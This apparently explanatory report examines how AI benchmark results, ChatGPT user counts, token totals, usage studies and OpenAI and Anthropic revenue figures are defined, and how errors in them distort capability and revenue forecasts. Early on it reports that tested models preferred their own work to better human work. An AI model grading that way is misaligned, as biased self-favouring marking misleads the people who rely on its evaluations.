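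Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about letting AI models mark one another.

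Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, yet their scores on these tasks differed by 17 points. With so few tasks, some of that gap may be luck, but it is large for two models with such similar index scores. If Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same, Anthropic's best model also improved by 17 points between the two reports, while OpenAI's didn't improve at all.

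The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Before the October report, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look too hard for AI. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose staff were judging software that might replace them. Their standards may be strict, though the token-budget mistake would be unacceptable almost anywhere.

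A model can fail the employee standard and still be useful. If a task takes somebody ten hours, and checking and repairing a model's attempt takes four, the model has saved six hours on work that Epoch would count as a failure. But if the mistakes are hard to spot, checking could take longer than doing the work. Epoch's percentages don't show which is more common.

### Other tests of useful work

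Other outside tests find that models often do most of a job well but don't finish it properly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave them 91 office tasks that involved thousands of messy files and conflicting requests. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met a higher share of the marking criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent.

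A model can earn a respectable average score and still complete very few tasks in full. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*. It meets all ten with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 1 percent when *p* is 0.65 and about 14 percent when *p* is 0.82. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true rates would probably be higher. Still, a forecaster who treats an average score of 82 percent as the share of jobs that AI can finish will be far too optimistic.

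The Remote Labor Index directly measures whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs gave agents the projects, and people compared the results with a paid professional's work. In July 2026, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's on about 16 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best earlier model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

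Benchmark scores and practical usefulness have been rising together, even though a score is a poor estimate of how much work a model can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) made a similar point in February about the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of paid work, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected models that improved on these benchmarks to become more useful too, but the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job, which also involves working out what the task should be.

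## What do AI companies' user, usage and revenue figures count?

Outsiders with enough money can rerun a benchmark, but they can't see OpenAI's logins or Anthropic's invoices. They can only compare the companies' figures with each other, with surveys and, since Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, with one set of financial accounts. Few of the figures look false, but many count something other than what readers assume. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are accounts and browsers, so the number of people is probably lower. OpenAI's reported annualised revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion in October 2026, although its sales hadn't fallen, because the two figures used different accounting methods.

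### How many people use ChatGPT each week?

OpenAI announced the 1.2 billion figure at its developer conference in September 2026. On 4 December, people on social media questioned it by pointing to a footnote in a 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji and colleagues, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Radar Digital doesn't name whoever raised the point, but mentions that the business website FourWeekMBA took it up. The critics had no new data, and the footnote had been public for more than a year.

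According to the footnote, one person can be counted more than once if they have a second account, clear their cookies or use a device without signing in. Message limits on free accounts give heavy users a reason to open a second one. Other habits, such as sharing a family login, lower the count.

Suppose a week's total contains *A* accounts and *B* browsers, the average signed-in person has *a* accounts, and the average signed-out person uses *b* browsers. Then

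people = *A*/*a* + *B*/*b*

inflation factor = (*A* + *B*) / (*A*/*a* + *B*/*b*).

The table applies this to 1.2 billion users with mild, moderate and harsh assumptions.

| Signed-out share | Accounts per signed-in person | Browsers per signed-out person | People | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.3 | 1.15 billion | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.06 billion | 1.14 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 2 | 0.89 billion | 1.34 |

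All these inputs are guesses. Chatterji and colleagues disclosed only that signed-out users were a minority up to the middle of 2025. The formula also doesn't correct for people who appear in both groups in the same week, which would lower the number of people further. But the researchers had seen the data and expected the count to exceed the number of people only "somewhat", which fits the first two rows better than the last. Even the harsh assumptions give an estimate of about 900 million people a week.

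The recent growth in ChatGPT's user count is a better reason for caution than the footnote. The count grew about 2 percent a month from late February 2026, when it passed 900 million weekly users, to the end of July, when it was about to reach one billion. It then grew 9 or 10 percent a month, reaching 1.2 billion two months later. In early December OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion". New products or the start of the school year could explain the jump, but so could a wider definition of a user. The published counts had already changed from signed-in users to all users between late 2024 and mid-2025. Radar Digital notes that it isn't clear when OpenAI began adding signed-out visitors to its public figures, or whether it still counts as it did in 2025. Nobody has produced evidence that the company manipulated the number.

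OpenAI announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users", as CTV News (2026) reported. That sentence doesn't give the period over which users count as active, and it refers to OpenAI's models rather than to ChatGPT.

An outside estimate supports the rough scale of OpenAI's user count. Sensor Tower, a market research company that estimates mobile app use, put ChatGPT at one billion monthly app users by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI's weekly count, which also covers the website, was then between 900 million and one billion. If 70 percent of the monthly app users opened the app in any given week, there were 700 million weekly app users, and OpenAI's count would need another 200 to 300 million people who used only the website. That is plausible, but so is a smaller number of website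 users plus some double counting. Sensor Tower's estimate makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was counting everybody twice, but it can't show whether the count was 5 or 20 percent too high.

Some differences in definition barely change the count. In August 2025, OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users covered every version of ChatGPT, including the business and education plans, according to a CNBC report cited in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. Chatterji and colleagues gave the same figure for consumer plans alone. OpenAI had only about five million paying business users, so including them would have added less than 1 percent.

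The definition matters more for paying customers. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in February 2026 and 100 million paid plans in December. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) pointed out that the February figure covered only consumers, while the December figure also includes business plans. DoNews reported that ChatGPT had more than nine million paying business users in February, so the like-for-like rise is from about 59 million to 100 million, or roughly 70 percent. At that rate the number of paying customers doubles in about 12 months, compared with nine months if the two OpenAI figures are compared directly.

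OpenAI now also uses its figure of 1.2 billion users to sell advertising. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad platform, but ads run only on the free plan and the low-cost "Go" plan, in 89 countries. Advertisers can therefore reach fewer than 1.2 billion people, even if every user is a different person. User counts may soon matter less inside the company. Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has told employees to prioritize a measure of expected future revenue over user counts.

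### Why surveys give much smaller numbers

Surveys of American businesses and workers show far less use than the 1.2 billion figure might suggest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, a share that hadn't grown.

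| Figure | Who or what it covers | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1.2 billion | Accounts and browsers worldwide | Using ChatGPT once in a week for any purpose |
| Census Bureau, about 25% | US businesses | The business uses AI |
| Gallup, 53% | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year |
| Gallup, 16% | US employees | Using AI at work every day |
| McKinsey, 37% | Companies in its survey | Any reported effect on operating profit |

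The Census Bureau and Gallup results are consistent because most businesses are small and employees aren't spread evenly among businesses. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have five employees each and ten have 300 each. If all ten large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, then 25 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 3,075 of the 3,450 workers, or 89 percent. If six in ten of those workers use AI at least occasionally, they make up 53 percent of all workers. If three in ten of the users do so every day, they are 16 percent of all workers. The example leaves out some real cases, such as employees who use their own ChatGPT accounts at businesses that would tell the Census Bureau they don't use AI.

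McKinsey's figure for companies profiting from AI is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for companies using it, but the two surveys cover different groups of companies. McKinsey surveys companies in many countries, many of them large, while the Census Bureau's total includes a great many small American businesses. McKinsey also counts "any effect" on profits, so its 37 percent probably includes companies where AI made very little difference.

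None of these surveys covers most of what people do with ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 73 percent of messages on consumer plans in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work. OpenAI counts a retired teacher in India who asks ChatGPT about cricket every Sunday, but the Census Bureau and Gallup do not. Gallup's 16 percent is therefore more useful than the 1.2 billion for forecasting AI's effect on office jobs, but less useful for forecasting the size of the audience for ads.

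### What token totals show

Token totals measure how much text AI models process, and most of that text is sent and read by software, not people. In October 2026, Alphabet's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. That is about 170,000 tokens, or 130,000 words, a month for every person in the world. This is the length of a long novel, far more than the average person plausibly reads through these models.

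The kind of task matters a great deal. An AI agent usually works in steps, and at each step the model reads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, then over *n* steps the model reads

*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier text, a 20-step task uses 210,000 tokens and a 40-step task uses 820,000, almost four times as many. Developers often charge less for text that a model has just read, but the repeated text can still count towards the total. So when customers move from short chats to long agent tasks, token totals can grow several-fold without any new customers. An agent that repeats steps needlessly also uses more tokens than one that gets the job right the first time.

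When prices fall, token use can grow much faster than revenue. OpenAI cut prices on 30 July 2026, and the investment bank TD Cowen looked at what happened to use of its models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Use of one model, Luna, rose about 14-fold, while the bank estimated that revenue from it rose 34 percent, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Use of a second model, Terra, rose about fivefold and revenue from it 45 percent. If the comparisons cover the same periods, average revenue per token fell by about 90 percent for Luna, since 1.34 / 14 is about 0.10, and by about 71 percent for Terra.

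Even the 14-fold rise doesn't mean that demand for AI rose 14-fold. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models easily, so some must have moved to Luna from other companies' models or from OpenAI's more expensive ones. OpenRouter also handles only part of OpenAI's sales.

Token totals are still useful for judging how heavily data centres are used, although a small model needs much less computing per token than a large one. UUNET's figures for its network were useful in a similar way. They gave its engineers a sound measure of how much capacity they needed, and problems began when other people mistook it for a measure of customer demand.

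### What the companies' usage studies release

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish studies of what people do with their chatbots. They release percentages but keep the conversations private. The privacy measures make the studies hard to check, even for the people who wrote them.

For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. A program removed personal information, and then an AI model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, without anyone on the team reading them. To test the sorting, the team compared the model's choices with human choices on WildChat, a public set of conversations whose participants had agreed to share them with researchers. Outsiders can repeat that test because the team also published its instructions to the model. The test shows that the model can sort messages like those in WildChat, but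 its accuracy on private messages may differ, because WildChat's participants used a different company's chatbot and knew that strangers might read what they wrote.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem. With a million conversations, the error from chance is a small fraction of a percentage point, but mistakes in sorting don't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose 27 percent of messages are really about work, and the model gets one in ten wrong in each direction. It will report

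0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 32 percent,

however many messages it sorts.

The study also left out business plans, signed-out users, deleted conversations and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages. People who use ChatGPT for confidential work are probably more likely to refuse, and companies with many such employees buy business plans. Work's share of all ChatGPT use was therefore probably higher than the study's 27 percent.

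A use's share of messages can also fall while the number of messages grows. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing, which includes editing and translation, dropped from 36 percent of messages in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. Total messages grew more than fivefold over that year, so writing messages more than tripled. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12 percent to about 5 percent of messages, but its message count roughly doubled. The team suggested that programmers had moved to tools outside ChatGPT that the study didn't cover, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

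Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported newer OpenAI data in which practical advice was the largest category, at 28.1 percent. Writing's share in July 2024 is 34 percent in this series but 36 percent in OpenAI's 2025 study. A change in the categories or the sample would explain the difference. Joining the two series would overstate the decline by two points.

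OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the count includes every task a person has ever tried and so cannot fall, even if that person is losing interest. The sample covers accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. Only people who signed up by the end of November could have six months of activity, so the six-month results describe about the first six weeks of sign-ups.

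The 50 percent rise in the first result is impressive if OpenAI counted people who quit as sending no messages. If it left them out of the average, the rise may mostly show that keen users stay longer.

Anthropic's best-known study, by Kunal Handa and colleagues, used a system called Clio to sort Claude conversations into thousands of topics, also mostly without people reading them. Chatterji and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers checked Clio by hand on 100 conversations it had flagged for review and 100 random ones. They also noted that programming made up 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations but only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages.

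That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first percentage is a share of work conversations and the second is a share of all messages. Technical help, the category that includes programming, made up just over 10 percent of ChatGPT's work-related messages in July 2025. With these more similar denominators, the gap is about threefold or slightly more, instead of eightfold. Programmers clearly favoured Claude, but a forecaster who treated either company's users as typical of everyone would badly misjudge the importance of programming.

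### How OpenAI's revenue went from $70 billion to $50 billion

In September 2026 Axios and other news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $70 billion. CNBC's figure was $68 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, reported that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

Mills (2026) explained the difference the same day in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of certain partner sales, but it gave investors a second, gross figure because they wanted to compare it with Anthropic, which reports gross revenue.

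The two figures allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI sells through partners. Let *G* be the gross figure, *N* the net figure, *P* the full value of partner sales and *r* the share that OpenAI keeps. Direct sales are the same in both figures, so

*G* − *N* = (1 − *r*) × *P*, and *P* = (*G* − *N*) / (1 − *r*).

If OpenAI keeps 20 percent of partner sales, as Semafor reported, the partners' $20 billion is the other 80 percent, so partner sales are $25 billion a year. OpenAI's share is $5 billion, and the other $45 billion of its net revenue comes from direct sales. If it keeps half, partner sales are $40 billion. News reports disagree about who the partners are. Mills wrote about cloud providers, while a person who spoke to CNBC mentioned partnerships with companies like the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

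Investors reacted badly to the new figure. The Nasdaq fell 1.25 percent on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 fell 0.5 percent, according to Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 8 percent. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5 percent, and Nvidia lost 2.9 percent. Both indexes had opened lower, so the new figure wasn't the only cause, but they fell faster after the report.

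The reaction had some basis, even though OpenAI's sales had not changed that morning. Oracle and CoreWeave need customers that can pay very large bills, and OpenAI's partners kept $20 billion of the $70 billion. An investor who had taken the full amount as OpenAI's income would have overestimated what it could spend on computing. OpenAI was also negotiating to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times $70 billion but 28 times the $50 billion left after the partners' share.

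### Is it fair to call the higher figure inflated?

Both accounting methods comply with US rules, and they give the same profit but different profit margins. Suppose the customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $80, and the developer spends $10 on computing. With gross accounting, the developer has revenue of $100, expenses of $90 and a profit of $10, which is a margin of 10 percent. With net accounting, it has revenue of $20, expenses of $10 and the same $10 profit, which is a margin of 50 percent.

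Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argued that Anthropic's method "inflates headline figures" compared with companies that report net revenue. This criticism seems unfair, because the revenue is what Anthropic's customers paid and accounting rules allow the method. The effect is also modest, with an inflation factor of at most 1.11 even for a reader who wants the net amount. For OpenAI, the factor is 70/50, or 1.4.

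"Inflated" is a fairer description of the September news stories about OpenAI, which gave its annualised revenue as $70 billion without mentioning that the figure followed a different method from OpenAI's usual one. Earlier reports had given $25 billion at the end of February, in Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), and just over $40 billion in mid-August. A reader who compared the August figure with the $70 billion would have thought that OpenAI had grown by up to 75 percent in about six weeks. Growth from $40 billion to $50 billion is 25 percent, which is still extremely fast.

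It is less clear that OpenAI misled anyone. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that investors "had been led to believe" the higher figure. If investors had asked for a figure comparable with Anthropic's, as Mills' sources said, they presumably knew what it counted. But those sources were anonymous, as was the person who gave CNBC a similar explanation in what Hürriyet Daily News called "an apparent pushback". OpenAI's investor documents, which would show whether the company labelled the number properly, aren't public.

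The gross figure is also better for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how much customers spend on OpenAI's models should use $70 billion, because the $50 billion figure leaves out money that customers paid. But a forecaster who adds OpenAI's gross sales to the revenue of the cloud providers that made some of those sales counts the same $80 out of every $100 twice.

### From a run rate to a quarter's sales

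Whichever accounting method a company uses, an annualised figure describes its latest sales as if they had lasted all year. For a company that grows at a steady rate, calculus gives the sales it made on the way. If the run rate rises from *R*₀ to *R*₁ over a period of *T* years, then

sales = *T* × (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / ln(*R*₁/*R*₀).

OpenAI's figures for 2025 show how far a run rate can be from a year's sales. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, put the figure at the end of the year at $21.4 billion. With those numbers, the formula gives sales for 2025 of

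(21.4 − 6) / ln(21.4/6) ≈ $12.1 billion.

If growth was steady, OpenAI's run rate at the end of the year was about 1.8 times its revenue for that year, though both figures would be accurate.

The same formula can be used to estimate OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026. Wheatley reported that OpenAI told investors its run rate had grown 77 percent during the quarter, so it started at about $28 billion. Sales for the three months would then be roughly $9.5 billion, or $38 billion at a yearly rate. At the end of September, $38 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion were each defensible as OpenAI's yearly revenue.

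### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November 2026, replacing some of the guesswork about its revenue with reported sales. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the exact figure as $16.956 billion and notes that auditors haven't yet checked it.

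Anthropic's July run rate, like its May one, is consistent with the filing. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculated that the $65 billion July run rate meant sales of about $5.4 billion a month. The filing's quarterly total averages $5.65 billion a month, which would fit a small rise in sales after July.

Monthly sales may have risen only a little after July. If July's sales were $5.4 billion, steady growth of about 4 percent a month in August and September would reach the quarterly total. Nolan reported growth of 47 percent from one quarter to the next, but July was already 40 percent above the monthly average for the second quarter, so most of the quarter's growth had happened by July. If July's sales were instead $5 billion, the later growth would be 12 or 13 percent a month. Quarterly accounts alone can't show which estimate is closer, but a run rate for September would.

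A quarterly revenue figure is harder to inflate than a run rate, because the company can't pick its best month. But it is also less current, since it averages over three months and is published weeks after they end. For a company growing very fast, the two figures differ widely.

| Measure of Anthropic's yearly revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales in the 12 months to 30 September 2026 | about $35 billion |
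| Run rate for July | $65 billion |
| Third-quarter sales multiplied by four | $68 billion |

According to a summary of the filing by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, more than 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion over the 12 months, or 74 percent of the total. That is about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, or about $230 each.

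The filing also shows how much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Sacra reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, while total revenue rose about twelvefold. If the retention figure covers all customers, about three-quarters of third-quarter revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year before. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, although none exceeded 10 percent.

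Nolan also reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, an effect that token totals can't measure. Without the cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by a little over 50 percent instead of 47 percent.

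## How much does a wrong figure change an AI forecast?

A figure that is always 40 percent too high makes a forecast too early by about half a doubling time, which is only a few months for something growing as fast as AI revenue. The forecast is much further off if the error grows or the company changes its definition partway through, because then the growth rate is wrong too. The best-known forecasts of AI capability take their growth rates mainly from outside testers. But in November 2026, OpenAI published a series about its own models in which one kind of progress seemed to speed up sevenfold, and outsiders can check little of it.

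### An error that stays the same

Suppose a quantity is now *x* and doubles every *D* months. It reaches a threshold *M* after

*T* = *D* × log₂(*M* / *x*) months.

If every published figure is too high by the same inflation factor *k*, a forecaster starts from *kx* and gets

*D* × log₂(*M* / *kx*) = *T* − *D* × log₂(*k*) months.

Overstating every figure by the same factor *k* doesn't change the forecast growth rate, because the ratio of each figure to the next stays the same. It does make the forecast date for reaching a threshold too early by log₂(*k*) doubling times, however distant the threshold is.

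Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year but reports $70 billion, because it has always overstated its revenue by 40 percent. If revenue doubles every eight months, it will reach $200 billion in 16 months. A forecaster who starts from $70 billion will predict about 12 months. The forecast is about four months early because a 40 percent overstatement equals about half a doubling (log₂(1.4) ≈ 0.49).

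### An error that grows

If the true quantity grows at a rate *g* each year and the inflation factor grows at a rate *h*, the published series grows at

(1 + *g*)(1 + *h*) − 1,

which is close to *g* + *h* when both are small. Take a quantity that grows 50 percent a year, with published figures that are accurate at first but whose inflation factor then rises 20 percent a year. The published growth rate is 1.5 × 1.2 − 1, or 80 percent. Five years on, a forecast at that rate is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times too high. Tenfold growth takes 5.7 years, but the forecaster expects it in 3.9.

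This kind of error is hard to notice early because the published figure is only 20 percent too high after one year. Treating UUNET's capacity as internet traffic was an extreme case because, by O'Dell's account, the ratio of capacity to traffic was quadrupling every year.

### A definition that changes partway

Now suppose revenue stays at $50 billion, but the company switches from net to gross accounting between one quarter and the next and reports $70 billion. A forecaster with only those two figures sees 40 percent growth in three months, which compounds to 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8-fold growth in a year, and forecasts revenue of about $270 billion a year later, more than five times the true figure. If the two figures were a year apart, the same switch would give a forecast of $98 billion. Accounting switches therefore distort forecasts most when the data cover a short period. Coverage of OpenAI's revenue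 in autumn 2026 mixed accounting methods within a few weeks.

A longer series reduces the effect of the jump but doesn't remove it. If revenue is flat and a forecaster fits an exponential curve to nine quarterly figures, the curve shows false growth of about 9 percent a year when only the last figure uses the new method, and about 25 percent a year when the last four do.

Something similar can happen when the series stays the same but the company behind it changes. Forecasters often track "the frontier", the best score by any model at each date. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, split that trend by company. It found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such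 change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed and Anthropic took the lead. A forecaster who counted these as two accelerations of the frontier would expect four times the original rate, even though each company had sped up only once.

### Where one forecast gets its numbers

Many forecasts of AI capability extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, projects that measure forward from a small number of inputs.

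| Input | Who supplies it | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Time that people need for each task | METR | Raises or lowers the horizon |
| Whether a model completes the task | METR | Raises or lowers the horizon |
| The models and their release dates | Developers | Bends the trend if a company holds a model back |
| Doubling time | METR's data, over a period the forecaster chooses | Stretches or shrinks the whole forecast |

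Only the models and their release dates come from developers. The forecast is most sensitive to the doubling time. METR originally estimated seven months, but according to the post, the time horizons of models released since 2024 have doubled about every three and a half months. Halving the doubling time halves the forecast time to reach any threshold, whereas a starting horizon that is 1.4 times too high shifts the forecast date by less than two months at the faster rate.

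But the starting horizon matters a great deal if it is wrong by much more than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements of their models on real work. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated the frontier horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure must have been about 12 minutes. Part of the 133-fold ratio is a difference between models, because it compares the frontier with OpenAI's own models.

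The table gives the date when each starting point would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

| Horizon on 1 September 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (from benchmarks) | June 2028 | April 2030 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's internal work) | July 2030 | June 2034 |

Even the bottom row may be optimistic. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the error in the benchmark estimate would grow over time. In this case, outsiders produced the flattering numbers, and the correction came from the companies' own data.

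Naam's comparison has problems too. He discusses the objections that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he measured, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a lot. If one task in five is impossible for anybody, no model can succeed on more than 80 percent of tasks at any length, so an 80 percent horizon would be tiny however good the models were. The benchmark side of the comparison is also getting less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

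More elaborate forecasts also model the causes of progress, and developers supply more of their inputs. One such input is algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing required halves about every eight months, an academic study put the gain at around threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. Small differences between these rates compound, so after four years Amodei's rate gives a 256-fold gain and Epoch's gives 64-fold.

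Another input is how much AI speeds up AI research, and almost all the evidence on that is inside the companies. METR saw a good deal of it at Anthropic in October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Forecasters can therefore use the conclusions but can't reproduce the reasoning behind them.

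Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so they may make past progress look like more than better ideas alone could have produced. He thinks this only slightly weakens the case for AI rapidly improving itself through software alone, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

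### Checking an index against company data

In Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, company figures have a smaller role. The study estimates how exposed 141 national economies are to AI. It uses no company data to build its index, only to check it. For each country, with *c* workers in an occupation whose exposure score is *e*,

national exposure = Σ(*c* × *e*) / Σ*c*.

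The employment counts come from national statistical offices through the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Its researchers produced the exposure scores using 1,640 workers' judgements of how far AI could automate a sample of tasks. Combining the two gives the average exposure of each country's workers, which ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

Murugan and colleagues then tested whether the index predicts three companies' statistics on AI use. Anthropic publishes Claude use per 100,000 working-age people, and an extra 0.10 of exposure went with 12 times as much use. Microsoft publishes the share of working-age people who use generative AI, and an extra 0.10 of exposure went with a share 19 percentage points higher. OpenAI publishes only countries' ranks for ChatGPT messages per person.

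If Anthropic had overstated use by 40 percent in every country, the estimated 12-fold rise in use for each 0.10 of exposure would not change, but it would if the overstatement were larger in more exposed countries. The fitted relationship implies about 300 times as much Claude use per person in Luxembourg as in Burundi. If that ratio were 1.4 times too high, the rise for each 0.10 of exposure would be about 10-fold instead of 12-fold, so the conclusion would still hold. Errors in OpenAI's data affect its ranks only if they change the order of countries, but the ranks don't show whether a country has twice the use of the country ranked below it or 20 times.

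The agreement between the index and the companies' data on AI use is weaker confirmation than it seems, because richer countries use more AI and have more office workers. National income alone explains 77 percent of the variation in exposure, so many other measures linked to income would probably predict AI use as well. Murugan and colleagues say that the index measures exposure and isn't a forecast of adoption, wages or net job losses.

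### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for things like solving problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token and averaging gives

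loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct one. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He wanted this measure to inform safety standards, including common limits that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

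Two days later, METR researchers calculated the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They used OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of code from OpenAI's codebase, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

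### Faster progress or a one-time catch-up?

At METR's new rate, the nine months after February 2026 would bring a fall of about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Someone who extends the new line would expect extraordinary progress, though the earlier line may be unusually flat. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

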